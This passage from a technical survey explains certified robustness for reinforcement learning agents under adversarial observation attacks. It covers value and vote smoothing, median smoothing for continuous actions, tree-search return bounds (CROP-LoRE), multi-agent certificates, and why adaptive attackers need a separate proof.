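The theorem concerns exact averages, but the deployed agent acts on estimates, drawing new noise at each step. Unlike the classifier of Cohen and colleagues, the agent cannot abstain when the estimates are too close. Wu and colleagues do not analyse the agent's sampling errors under attack, but their formulas imply that the guarantee weakens near the edge of the radius. An attack just inside R can leave the exact averages of a and b almost equal, and the estimate for b may then be higher nearly half the time.

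Sampling error affects less of the radius as the number of samples grows. Suppose there are two actions, with rescaled averages of 0.9 and 0.1, so R is 1.28σ. To keep the error probability below 10%, the averages must still differ by at least 2Δ after the attack. With 10,000 samples, this holds for attacks up to 1.25σ, which is almost all of R, but with 100 samples it holds only up to 0.97σ.

A 10% error probability at each step is too high for a long episode, but reducing it shrinks the certified radius only slightly. With 10,000 samples and an error probability of 1 in 50,000 per step, the guarantee still covers attacks up to 1.22σ. A certificate for the deployed agent should therefore use this smaller radius.

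### Which trained agents had the largest radii?

Wu and colleagues applied CROP-LoAct to agents from nine training methods.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| StdTrain | Ordinary DQN training |
| GaussAug | Adds Gaussian noise to every training frame |
| AdvTrain | Attacks half of the training frames with five-step PGD |
| SA-MDP (PGD) | Penalizes changes of the preferred action under attack, using PGD to look for the worst case |
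| SA-MDP (CVX) | Uses the same kind of penalty, but bounds the worst case by convex relaxation |
| RadialRL | Minimizes an upper bound on the training loss under attack |
| CARRL | Computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value under attack and takes the action with the highest bound; changes only how the agent acts, not its training |
| NoisyNet | Adds random noise to the network's weights |
| GradDQN | Trains on gradient attacks and maximizes the average of the worst returns |

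They tested the first six methods on the Atari games Freeway and Pong. They tested all nine on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and on Highway, a driving simulator. They report the radius at each step and the certified ratio, which is the share of steps whose radius is at least a given size. On the Atari games, they used networks that other researchers had trained and published for StdTrain, both SA-MDP versions and RadialRL. The rankings therefore compare particular networks, and a network from another training run of the same method could rank differently.

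In Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, RadialRL had the largest radii at every noise level up to σ = 1 and the highest certified ratios, followed by SA-MDP (CVX) and SA-MDP (PGD). The radii of StdTrain, GaussAug and AdvTrain stayed small even with more noise. Wu and colleagues describe the game's observations as colour images of 210 × 160 pixels. Shifting every colour value in such an image by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.25, which would fall within the radius of 1.6 that RadialRL reached at σ = 1.

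RadialRL lost its lead at higher noise levels. Its radius shrank as σ rose above 1, while the radii of both SA-MDP agents kept growing up to σ = 4, where they exceeded 2. For RadialRL, the extra noise eventually narrowed the gap between the averaged values more than the larger σ could offset.

With 10,000 samples and α = 0.05, a radius of 1.6σ is possible only if the gap between the two best actions covers at least 84% of the estimated range. Such a large gap is surprising in a game where one wasted step usually has little effect on the return. The estimated range may have been narrow, in which case clipping would have moved many values to its ends. At σ = 4, the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation four times the difference between black and white, yet the SA-MDP and RadialRL agents performed as well as before. These agents may be stable partly because they make little use of the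 picture, since a chicken that always walks forward still gets across the road some of the time.

Sun and colleagues later computed radii for CROP agents and got 0.0000 for most of them. They used 100 samples per step for their own agents. If they also used 100 for CROP, an action's averaged Q-value would need to lead by at least 24% of the range to get any certificate, and many of the zeros could result from too few samples. The zeros don't contradict the radii that Wu and colleagues found with 10,000 samples.

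On Pong, SA-MDP (CVX) did best, but the radii were much smaller. Wu and colleagues recommend noise levels between 0.01 and 0.03 for nearly all methods on this game. With 10,000 samples, the certified radius cannot exceed 2.25σ, so at these noise levels it is at most about 0.07. Changing every colour value in a full-size frame by 1/255 gives a shift about 18 times as large.

The radius in Pong also varies during play. It is low when the ball starts out towards the opponent and increases gradually after the opponent returns it. It climbs steeply as the ball approaches the agent's paddle and the agent hits it back, then drops when the opponent misses and the ball leaves the screen. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern with all six methods. It follows from the formula, because the radius grows with the gap between the Q-values, which is widest when a wrong move would lose the point. A low certified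 ratio may therefore largely reflect steps at which any action would do, and the ratio alone does not show whether the agent is vulnerable at the decisive moments.

Other methods performed best in the two environments with small observations. On CartPole, whose observation is four numbers, the methods were indistinguishable at low noise levels, and CARRL performed best as σ increased. Even StdTrain tolerated noise well there. On Highway, whose observation is a 5 × 5 table of vehicle positions and speeds, CARRL performed best at low noise levels, while SA-MDP (PGD) remained stable over a wide range of σ. CARRL's lower bounds are practical only for small observations, which ruled it out for the Atari games.

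A radius on CartPole is also harder to interpret than one for an image, because Wu and colleagues added the same noise to all four state variables without rescaling them. A noise level of 0.1 is about 6 degrees for the pole's angle, and an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees. The same noise is minor for the cart's position, since the cart can move 2.4 units either way.

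## Guarantees from action votes and from medians

A vote-smoothed agent keeps its action under attack if the base agent prefers that action on a large enough share of the noisy copies of the observation. The classifier theorem converts vote shares into a certified radius and doesn't require a known range of Q-values. Continuous actions can't be counted as votes, so the agent takes the median of the proposed actions instead. The proof then gives an interval that contains the attacked agent's action, which is a weaker guarantee than an unchanged action.

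### The vote radius

The base agent's choice π(s) is a classifier whose classes are the actions, so the half-space argument applies directly, with vote shares in place of class probabilities. If a has the largest share and b is the runner-up, a stays ahead under every attack shorter than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(v(s, a)) − Φ⁻¹(v(s, b)) ).

Sun and colleagues prove the same formula for S-DQN, their vote-smoothed agent, by applying the 1-Lipschitz lemma from the previous section to the vote shares, which are averages of zeros and ones. Their denoiser doesn't affect the proof, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any function of the noisy observation.

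### From counted votes to a certificate

The usual confidence bound for votes is the Clopper–Pearson bound. If an action gets k of n votes, the lower bound on its share is the value of p at which k or more votes would occur with probability α. When all n votes agree, pⁿ = α, so the bound is α^(1/n), as in the background section.

Sun and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality instead, as CROP-LoAct does. With their settings of m = 100 and α = 0.05, the margin Δ is 0.122. The table compares the radii for two actions at these settings.

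| Votes for the top action | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson | If the observed share were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | No certificate | 0.03σ | 0.25σ |
| 90 of 100 | 0.76σ | 0.98σ | 1.28σ |
| 100 of 100 | 1.16σ | 1.89σ | Unlimited |

Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the fact that unanimous votes leave little room for error. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) therefore lists Clopper–Pearson as the method for votes, and Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein bounds for continuous outputs. Even Clopper–Pearson is somewhat too conservative, according to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which proposes an optimal randomized version.

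The choice of bound affects the published radii. On RoadRunner, an Atari game where Sun and colleagues set σ to 0.05, their formula gives a radius of at most 0.058, and their best agent reached 0.0576. On Freeway, with σ = 0.1, the limit is 0.116 and the best agent reached 0.113. The votes must have been nearly unanimous at almost every step, so these figures mostly reflect the number of samples. The Clopper–Pearson bound would have raised the limit by about 60% with the same samples.

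With more than two actions, one also has to bound the runner-up's share. The classifier procedure of Cohen and colleagues avoids this but abstains unless the top action clearly has more than half the votes. If four actions have shares of 0.45, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15, the procedure certifies nothing, although the exact shares give a radius of 0.36σ. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the alternative of bounding each share separately and dividing α by the number of bounds (a Bonferroni correction), which keeps the total error probability at α.

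Actions that do the same thing can also split the vote. In Pong, two of the six actions move the paddle up. If the policy chooses to move up on 60% of the copies but divides them equally between those two actions, an action that moves the paddle down can win with 40%. Counting equivalent actions as one class solves this, and the theorem holds for the merged classes too.

As with averages, the guarantee weakens near the edge of the radius when the agent takes few samples. If action a has a share of 0.9 against one rival, the radius is 1.28σ. But an agent with 100 votes per step picks the wrong action about a quarter of the time under an attack of length 1.2σ, and about 1% of the time under an attack of length 1σ.

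Teams of agents need a certificate for the joint action. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes a radius for each agent's most frequent action and takes the smallest as the radius for the team. One agent with a nearly tied vote can therefore reduce the team's radius to nearly zero, even if that agent's action hardly matters at that moment.

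### Votes compared with averages

The table gives the certified action and radius for four cases, each with two actions. The radii assume exact averages and shares, except for the vote in the second row, which uses 10,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.001. Q-values range from 0 to 10 in the first three cases and from −100 to 0 in the last.

| Q-values on the noisy copies | Value smoothing | Vote smoothing |
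|---|---|---|
| a: 10 on 40% of copies, otherwise 0; b: always 3 | a, 0.14σ | b, 0.25σ |
| a: always 5.05; b: always 4.95 | a, 0.0125σ | a, 3.2σ |
| a: 10 and b: 0 on 55% of copies; a: 4 and b: 5 on the rest | a, 0.68σ | a, 0.13σ |
| Drive on: 0 on 90% of copies, −100 on the rest; brake: always −1 | Brake, 0.52σ | Drive on, 1.28σ |

In the first case, the two methods certify opposite actions for the same network and observation. Both certificates are correct because each covers a different agent. Together, they guarantee that the two agents will still choose different actions under any attack with norm below 0.14σ.

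Voting gives a much larger radius in the second case. The value radius must allow for every network with averages of 5.05 and 4.95, including one whose values jump between 0 and 10. Such a network could rank action a first on only about half the copies, so unanimous votes rule it out. The vote radius depends on how consistently the base agent ranks the actions, not on the size of the gap between their values. In cell 5 of the corridor with γ = 0.99, where CROP-LoAct could certify nothing with 10,000 samples, the same samples give a vote radius of 3.2σ if the noise never changes the Q-values.

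The third case shows that the vote radius isn't always larger. Action a is much better on 55% of the copies and slightly worse on the others. A small shift in the noise can reverse the 55 to 45 vote but not the order of the two actions' averages, because the averages reflect the size of the differences.

The last case is the dangerous one. A car can brake for a reward of −1 or drive on, which gives a reward of 0 on 90% of the noisy copies and −100, for a crash, on the other 10%. Driving on has an average value of −10, so the value-smoothed car brakes. The vote-smoothed car drives on, and its certificate guarantees that no attack shorter than 1.28σ can make it brake. The vote shares are the same whether the noise creates a false obstacle on 10% of the copies, in which case driving on is the right decision, or hides a real one on 90%, in which case driving on causes a crash.

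Published radii are equally poor indicators of how well an agent plays. On Pong, Sun and colleagues report a radius of 0.0619 for one of their S-DQN agents and 0.0615 for a value-smoothed SA-MDP agent. Without an attack, the S-DQN agent scored 20.4 and the SA-MDP agent scored −21, the lowest possible score. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, the policies with the largest mean radius, 0.207, had low success rates without an attack.

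### Medians for continuous actions

A policy for a robot's joint might return a force of 0.301 on one noisy copy and 0.297 on the next. No force wins a vote, because almost every copy produces a different one. Averaging the forces is possible, but the bound on the average depends on the full range of forces, as it does for Q-values.

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, solved this problem for object detectors, whose outputs include the coordinates of boxes around objects. They replace the average by a percentile. For a base function f with a single number as output, let h_p(s) be the value that f(s + η) stays below with probability p. The median is h_0.5. For every attack of length less than ε, they prove that

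h_q(s) ≤ h_0.5(s + δ) ≤ h_r(s), where q = Φ(−ε/σ) and r = Φ(ε/σ).

The proof converts the numerical output into a class by setting a threshold y and calling an output low if it is at most y. By the half-space argument, an attack of length ε can raise the probability of a low output from q to at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ ). This limit is one half when q = Φ(−ε/σ), so if y is the q-th percentile for that q, the median cannot fall below y. The same argument gives the upper bound.

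Suppose forces can range from −1 to 1, and the policy's outputs on noisy copies are roughly Gaussian with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.05. With σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, q is 0.31 and r is 0.69, so the median under attack lies between 0.275 and 0.325. For the average, the best bound from the mean and range alone is −0.09 to 0.62, an interval about 14 times as wide. If the range were unlimited, the mean alone would give no bound on the average under attack.

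The median's interval is narrow only when the outputs lie close together. If the policy steers hard right on 60% of the copies and hard left on 40%, the median is hard right, but the interval for the same attack stretches from hard left to hard right. (The average would steer nearly straight ahead, which may be worse than either.)

For actions with several coordinates, Sun and colleagues take the median of each coordinate separately and prove the interval for each. The combined action can then be one that the base policy never proposed. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle, and the base policy steers left without braking on a third of the noisy copies, steers right without braking on another third, and brakes while going straight on the rest. The median steering is straight ahead and the median braking force is zero, so the car hits the obstacle, which every proposed action would have avoided.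 The interval theorem certifies that attacks of size up to 0.43σ leave this combined action unchanged.

Sampling adds error to the percentiles computed for the certificate and to the median on which the deployed agent acts. Chiang and colleagues allow for the error in the percentiles by choosing slightly more extreme sampled values, with 2,000 samples per image and 99.999% confidence for each bound. Sun and colleagues shift the median's percentile by Δ before computing q and r, which covers the error in the median but not the error in the percentiles. In the force example with 100 samples, their formula widens the interval to about 0.26–0.34, while allowing for both errors gives about 0.23–0.37.

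### Stochastic policies

For each action coordinate, PPO's network returns the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, from which the agent draws its action. Sun and colleagues' version, S-PPO, takes the median of the means and the median of the standard deviations over the noisy copies. During training, the agent draws actions from a Gaussian with these medians as its mean and standard deviation. During testing, it always uses the median of the means as its action. The action interval applies to this deterministic agent. If the agent also drew random actions in testing, the interval would limit only the centre of their distribution.

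Voting works for a stochastic policy with discrete actions, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues also covers random base functions. The vote on each noisy copy can be an action drawn from the policy or the policy's most likely action. The two rules can give very different radii. If the policy chooses a with probability 0.55 and b with probability 0.45 on every copy, drawn actions give a radius of 0.13σ even with unlimited samples. The most likely action is always a, so 10,000 votes under the second rule give a radius of 3.2σ at α = 0.001. The deployed agent has to use the same rule as the certificate.

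### Why a bounded action is weaker than an unchanged one

An unchanged action leaves the episode as it was, but a small change in the action alters the state from which the next interval has to start. Small errors can build up quickly. For example, a constant force error of 0.025 newtons moves a frictionless one-kilogram cart 1.25 metres off course after ten seconds and 5 metres after twenty. A policy would normally correct this drift, but an attacker who controls the observations can help hide it.

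Sun and colleagues measure the width of the intervals by the action divergence, which is the distance between the upper and lower bounds on the action, divided by 2ε and averaged over states and attack sizes. On Hopper, S-PPO trained with SA-PPO's penalty had a divergence of 0.66, compared with 1.4 for an SA-PPO agent smoothed only in testing. A PPO agent trained against a learned attacker and then smoothed had a divergence of 17. At ε = 0.1, that corresponds to a distance of 3.4, nearly the full diagonal of Hopper's three-dimensional range of actions, so the certificate rules out almost no actions.

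Sun and colleagues point out that the agents with the lowest divergence also did well under attack, but this relation does not always hold. On Hopper, an S-PPO agent trained against a learned attacker had a divergence of 9.0, about 14 times that of the agent with SA-PPO's penalty, yet its lowest average return across four attacks was higher, at 1,752 against 1,523. This can happen if every action in the wider interval keeps the robot upright while the narrower one contains an action that makes it fall.

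An interval is enough when the rest of the system can tolerate every value in it. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) uses median smoothing on a network that predicts a vehicle's dynamics parameters from an image, and passes the prediction to a robust controller for lateral motion. If the attack is within the certified radius, the predicted parameters stay within the range the controller can safely handle. A learned policy that sets forces directly does not pass its output through such a controller, so bounding its return requires tracking the effects of its actions through the episode.

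## From single decisions to total reward by search

Certified radii bound an agent's return directly only if every radius along the episode is larger than the per-step budget ε. For other cases, CROP-LoRE, another of Wu and colleagues' algorithms for the value-smoothed agent, plays out every trajectory that an attacker might cause. The lowest return among them is a worst-case bound for that agent, but the number of trajectories can grow exponentially with episode length.

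### When one step has no certificate

In a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, the return cannot change if ε is below the smallest radius in the episode. If any radius is smaller than ε, the attacker may be able to lead the agent into states that the other radii don't cover.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues described how to handle uncertified steps by trying every possible action at each one. With n uncertified steps and m actions, this takes mⁿ trajectories, or about a million for 20 steps with two actions. (Their appendix prints the formula as nᵐ.) Kumar and colleagues conclude that one failed step makes such a return certificate either empty or impractical to compute. CROP-LoRE shows that the computation is sometimes feasible.

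### A radius for each lower-ranked action

The per-state radius only tells when the runner-up might overtake the best action. CROP's fourth theorem extends it to the other actions. Let a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on be the actions in order of their rescaled averages q̄, and let

r_k = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(q̄(s, a₁)) − Φ⁻¹(q̄(s, a_{k+1})) ).

Under any attack shorter than r_k, the agent's action is one of the top k. The proof is the same as before, with a_{k+1} replacing the runner-up.

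If three actions have rescaled averages of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, r₁ is 0.38σ and r₂ is 0.77σ. An attack of length 0.5σ could make the agent take the second action, although the theorem does not show that such an attack exists, but it cannot make the agent take the third. A search based on these radii can include trajectories that no attacker could cause, so the lowest total reward it finds may be below the true worst case but not above it.

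### How CROP-LoRE searches

The search builds a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions.

1. Set ε to 0 and play the episode from the starting state. At each state, smooth the Q-values as in CROP-LoAct and compute the radius of every alternative action. Put these alternatives in a priority queue, which always returns the entry with the smallest radius first.
2. Take the first alternative from the queue and raise ε to its radius. No new action becomes possible between the old ε and this one, so the values in between need no check.
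3. Go back to the state where this alternative arose, take the action and play on. In each new state, follow every action whose radius is at most ε and put the others in the queue.
4. Once every branch for this ε is complete, record the lowest return found so far. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty or ε reaches a chosen limit.

A single run thus gives the certified return for every ε up to the limit, as a step function that drops at some of the critical values.

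Wu and colleagues shorten the search in two ways. If rewards are never negative, a branch that has already collected as much as the lowest known return cannot end with a lower one, so the search abandons that branch (pruning). The search also stores results for states it has explored (memoization), which helps when different action sequences lead to the same state, as when a paddle moves up then down or down then up.

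### A three-step example

An agent with two actions plays three steps and collects rewards of 4, 3 and 3, for a return of 10. The radii at these steps are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.3.

At ε = 0.1, only the second step branches. The other action there gives no reward and leads to a new state with radius 0.15, so the attacker cannot change the next action. That action gives a reward of 3, so this branch has a return of 7. The tree has two leaves, with returns of 10 and 7, so the certified return is the smaller, 7.

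The table shows what happens as ε grows.

| ε reaches | Newly possible trajectories | Their returns | Certified return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Preferred action at every step | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | Other action at step 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.15 | Other action at steps 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | Other action at step 1; other action at steps 1 and 3 | 6 and 1 | 1 |

At ε = 0.2, the attacker may be able to change the first action, which leads to states that the search has not yet explored. The second state on this new branch has a radius of 0.4 and the third has a radius of 0.1. Because 0.1 is already below ε, both actions are possible in the third state, and the certified return falls from 4 to 1. This drop cannot be predicted from the radii of the original episode.

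At ε = 0.3, a branch also becomes possible at the last step of the original episode. The agent has already collected a reward of 7 by then, more than the lowest known return of 1, so the search prunes this branch without running it.

Sometimes one outcome matters more than the return, as with the corridor robot and the stairs. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) looks for the smallest ε at which an attacker can steer the agent to an unsafe state. Any smaller attack leaves the agent safe, though it may still lower the return.

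### What the search requires

The search needs an environment that it can rewind, because it has to return to earlier states and try other actions, but it does not need the transition rules. Atari emulators can be rewound, and a fixed random seed makes the games deterministic. A physical robot cannot be rewound, so the search would have to run in a simulator, and the bound would then apply to the simulator. If transitions were random, the tree would also have to branch over every possible result of each action.

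The bound holds for only one starting state. Zhang and colleagues had the same limitation on Pong, where they could certify every step of an episode but could not check all the random starting conditions.

The search time depends on how many states the search explores. Wu and colleagues' searches took from a few hours to five days. At 2 seconds per state, their fastest speed, a search can explore about 216,000 states in five days. If every action stayed possible at every step, this would cover 17 steps with two actions, or 7 steps with the six actions of Pong. Their Atari searches could cover 200 steps only because most branches either ended early or never opened.

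Near-ties between actions make the tree grow even without an attack. If the best action leads another by less than the sampling margin 2Δ, CROP-LoRE gives the other action a radius of 0 and correctly follows both, since the sampling agent might take either. In a game where most single steps hardly matter, such ties can occur at almost every step, and 200 in a row would give 2²⁰⁰ action sequences.

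On CartPole and Highway, Wu and colleagues shortened the search to 10 steps because these tasks give a reward at nearly every step. CartPole gives one point for each step that the pole stays up, so pruning can end a branch only after it has lasted as long as the worst branch found so far. A 10-step bound is not very informative for this task, because even a policy that always pushes the cart in the same direction usually keeps the pole up for 8 to 10 steps.

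Long episodes therefore need bounds that can be computed without search, such as those from Kumar and colleagues' theorem for the single-draw agent or Li and colleagues' convex optimization.

### How much confidence is left

Each explored state adds a chance of a false radius. Wu and colleagues give the confidence of the whole certificate as (1 − α)^N, where N is the number of explored states that the attacker might attack, and they use α = 0.05. With N = 100, the confidence is about 0.6%. The undisturbed 200-step episode alone has 200 states, which gives about 0.004%.

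They reply that an attacker can usually perturb only a few steps, so N is small in practice. This conflicts with their threat model, in which a worst-case attacker perturbs every observation. The reply would also fail for a weaker attacker. An attacker who can perturb only five of 200 steps can still choose which five, so the radii have to be correct at all 200 states and at the states on any branch that the first perturbation can lead to.

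These percentages are guaranteed minimums, so the bounds may be right more often. A false radius, for example, lowers the true worst case only if the action it wrongly excludes leads to a lower return. Still, a guaranteed confidence of 0.6% is too low for a certificate to count as proof.

A smaller α solves most of the problem but moderately widens the margin Δ. Suppose the search explores at most 100,000 states with six actions each, and we want 95% confidence that every average is within its margin on both sides. Dividing 0.05 by the 1.2 million bounds gives an α of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which raises Δ from 1.2% to 2.9% of the range. Taking about six times as many samples per state would bring Δ back to 1.2%.

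### Results on Freeway and Pong

On Freeway, the agent earns a point each time the chicken crosses the road. RadialRL had the highest certified returns, followed by SA-MDP (CVX), SA-MDP (PGD), AdvTrain and GaussAug. The table gives the values Wu and colleagues report to show the effect of the noise level.

| Agent | ε | Certified return at lower σ | Certified return at higher σ |
|---|---|---|---|
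| SA-MDP (CVX) | 0.001 | 3 (σ = 0.005) | 1 (large σ) |
| RadialRL | 1.2 | 2 (σ = 0.75) | 1 (σ = 1.0) |
| RadialRL | 1.5 | 1 (σ = 1.5) | 0 (σ = 4.0) |

Larger attacks generally needed more noise, but excess noise lowered the bound. An ε of 1.2 is almost enough to shift every colour value by 1/255 at every step, so two guaranteed crossings are a strong result against an attack that large. The scores are low because 200 steps are only a small part of a game in which a good agent scores 34.

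On Pong, the search gave non-zero bounds only for small noise levels and a narrow range of small attacks. SA-MDP (CVX) did better than RadialRL and SA-MDP (PGD), and the other methods had no clear order. To make pruning possible, Wu and colleagues changed the reward so that a lost ball carries no penalty. (They describe this change under Freeway, but only Pong has a ball.) The bound therefore counts only points won, and a bound of 0 gives no guarantee.

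Wu and colleagues compared the bounds with the returns under a ten-step PGD attack at every time step, run once from the same starting state. No attacked return fell below its bound, and the two were equal over a wide range of ε. Where they are equal, that value is the worst-case return for that starting state, apart from sampling error, because the attack reached it and the search ruled out anything lower. Such agreement is easier to reach with scores between 0 and 3, though, than on a finer scale. On Highway, a clear gap remained for RadialRL and CARRL at high noise levels, which could mean either that PGD missed a stronger attack or that the search followed trajectories no attacker could cause.

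Several agents also had the same return under PGD but very different certified returns.

### Teams of agents

In *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues apply the search to teams in which each agent acts on its own observation and all agents share one reward, using vote smoothing for each agent. A team of N agents over T steps needs N × T certificates, so errors add up even faster than for one agent.

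For single steps, they limit these errors with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Each agent gets a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as many votes for its top action if the true share were one half. The procedure sorts the H p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/H, and accepts the first k. If four agents have p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2 and α is 0.05, it accepts three. A Bonferroni correction, which compares each p-value with 0.05/4, accepts only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts more because it limits only the expected share of false certificates among those accepted. A bound on the return requires the stronger guarantee that Bonferroni gives, a limit on the chance of any false certificate.

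Before this test, the procedure multiplies each p-value by the agent's importance. This importance is the team's Q-value for the chosen joint action minus its average when only that agent's action varies according to its vote shares. An agent whose choice hardly matters then passes almost automatically. But the product is no longer a valid p-value. Doubling all rewards would double every agent's importance and make certificates harder to get, even with the same votes. The procedure also leaves agents that fail the test out of the team's radius, so this radius does not certify the joint action.

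The tree search uses the weighted p-values without the Benjamini–Hochberg step. If an agent passes the test, the search keeps only its most frequent action. Otherwise it tries the agent's two most frequent actions, so four uncertain agents give 16 joint actions at one step. The search outputs the lowest team return in the tree and the smallest radius it found, which is the attack size the bound is meant to cover.

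For an uncertain agent, the radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower bound on the combined vote share of its top two actions. As written, this radius is too large for agents with three or more actions. Suppose two actions have 45% of the votes each and a third has 10%. The formula then gives a radius of 1.28σ, but an attack of 1.2σ could cut the first two to about 27% each and raise the third to 47%, so the agent would take an action that the search never tried. One of the top two is guaranteed to win only while their combined share stays above two thirds, which in this example holds for attacks of up to 0.85σ.

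Mu, Ruan and colleagues tested teams of two agents on Checkers and four on Switch, both small grid games. They trained the teams with VDN, which adds up the agents' Q-values, and with QMIX, which combines the Q-values using a learned network. Each cell below gives the certified return, then the return under PGD.

| Team | σ = 0.03 | Radius | σ = 0.1 | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, VDN | 79.84 / 79.84 | 0.0117 | 79.84 / 79.84 | 0.0309 |
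| Checkers, QMIX | 19.96 / 19.96 | 0.0144 | 19.96 / 19.96 | 0.0384 |
| Switch, VDN | 19.4 / 19.4 | 0.0147 | 14 / 14.4 | 0.036 |
| Switch, QMIX | −20 / −20 | 0.0173 | −20 / −20 | 0.038 |

The bounds match the attacked returns almost everywhere. The largest gap was on Switch with VDN at σ = 0.06, where the lower bound from the search was 14.4 and the team's return under PGD attack was 19.4. The radius printed in the paper for this case, 0.284, is probably a misprint for 0.0284, since 10,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.01 can certify a radius of at most 3.3σ, or about 0.2. The QMIX team on Switch matches its bound only because its return is so low even without an attack.

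On Checkers, one of the two VDN agents always had a much larger radius than the other, while the QMIX agents' radii were closer. Mu, Ruan and colleagues suggest that VDN lets one agent learn only a simple strategy once its partner has learned a useful one. If so, the agent with the larger radius may be the one that contributes less.

They also ran their search on single SA-MDP agents in Freeway, with the same tree structure and 200 steps, and obtained higher certified returns than CROP-LoRE. They attribute this to the vote-based radii and to excluding actions that received no votes. But the two methods build different smoothed agents from the same network, so part of the difference may come from how well each agent plays.

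## Why sequential decisions need a new proof: the adaptive attacker

Applying the half-space argument to a whole episode at once bounds the single-draw agent's return without a search, provided the attacker fixes every change before the episode starts. The argument fails against an adaptive attacker, who chooses each change after seeing how the agent responded to earlier noise. Kumar and colleagues proved that the same bound still holds in this case.

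### An episode as one long noise vector

An episode of H steps with d numbers per observation uses H × d noise values, which together form one Gaussian vector. Wu and colleagues define a function F that maps a list of changes, one per observation, to the base agent's return when those changes are added to its observations. The single-draw agent's return is then F(η), where η = (η₁, …, η_H) is the noise of the whole episode. Under an attack δ = (δ₁, …, δ_H), the return is F(δ + η).

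F now takes the place of the image classifier. Let p be the probability that the return reaches some target when nobody attacks. A fixed attack δ moves the centre of the noise cloud and leaves its shape alone, so the agent still reaches the target with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ), where ‖δ‖₂ = √( ‖δ₁‖₂² + … + ‖δ_H‖₂² ).

An attack of ℓ2 length 0.05σ at each of 400 steps has a total ℓ2 length of 0.05σ × √400 = σ. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues also applies when the environment is random, which makes F a random function.

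### Where the argument breaks

By the second step, the attacker may know something about η₁, because the agent's first action depends on it. If the corridor robot is in cell 5 and steps right, the noise probably made its position look like cell 2 or 3. The attacker can use this when choosing δ₂.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step episode in which the true observations never vary. At the first step, the noisy observations with and without an attack follow two overlapping Gaussians of the same shape, as in classification. At the second step, the attacker's change to the observation depends on the agent's first action, so the joint distribution of the two noisy observations is no longer a shifted copy of the original Gaussian.

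Suppose each observation is a single number and σ = 1. The attacker leaves the first observation alone, then adds 1 to the second if η₁ was positive and subtracts 1 if it was negative. Without the attack, both readings have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The attack raises the second reading's variance to 2 and its correlation with the first to 0.56, whereas a fixed shift would change neither.

This freedom can make an attack much stronger. For example, a robot at a fork takes two steps, and its sensor should read 0 at both. It takes the left path if its first noisy reading is negative and the right path otherwise. On the left path, it falls if the second reading is above 1.645σ, and on the right path, it falls if the second reading is below −1.645σ. The table gives the robot's chance of success when the attacker has a total budget of σ.

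| Attack | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Best attack fixed in advance | 84.5% |
| Adaptive attack | 74% |

An attacker who must decide in advance has to target one path. The best fixed attack uses about 0.4σ to make the left path more likely and the remaining 0.92σ to raise the second reading, which is wasted whenever the robot goes right. The adaptive attacker sees which path the robot takes, then uses the whole budget in the harmful direction. Testing this robot only against fixed attacks would greatly overestimate its robustness.

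### The gap in CROP

Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They bound the mean and percentiles of the single-draw agent's return with another algorithm, CROP-GRE, which plays many noisy episodes without an attacker. They write that it "cannot be applied against an adaptive attacker", because one would have to know the noise at every step beforehand. But drawing all the noise beforehand doesn't change its distribution. The restriction comes instead from their proof, which compares F without an attack to F under one fixed sequence δ.

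CROP-LoAct and CROP-LoRE do not have this limitation. A certified radius at a state covers every change up to that size, however the attacker chose it. Earlier certificates for single steps hold against adaptive attackers too, although Kumar and colleagues describe them as defences against a non-adaptive attacker.

### What the attacker may know

The attacker in Kumar and colleagues' theorem chooses δₜ after seeing every state and clean observation up to the current one, along with all earlier actions and noisy observations, and so knows all the earlier noise. The attacker may also randomize this choice. The bound still holds if the attacker knows the network's weights or has watched thousands of earlier episodes, because the theorem covers every possible strategy and the noise in a new episode is fresh.

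The attacker can see everything except the noise for the current and later steps. The theorem would be false without this restriction. For example, in a one-step game where the agent succeeds if the error in its reading is less than 1.96σ in either direction, it succeeds 95% of the time without an attack. An attacker with a budget of σ who cannot see the noise can lower this to 83%. One who sees the noise first can always push the reading further in the direction of the error. The agent then succeeds only if the noise alone is less than 0.96σ in either direction, which happens 66% of the time. This is below the theorem's lower bound of 74% for this budget. The agent must therefore add its noise after the attacker has acted, using random numbers the attacker cannot predict.

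### The most fragile outcome

The proof starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the classifier theorem also uses. Among all events that have a given probability without the attack, the lemma identifies the one that is least likely under the attack.

A case with four possible outcomes shows how this works.

| Outcome | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without attack | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
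| Probability under attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

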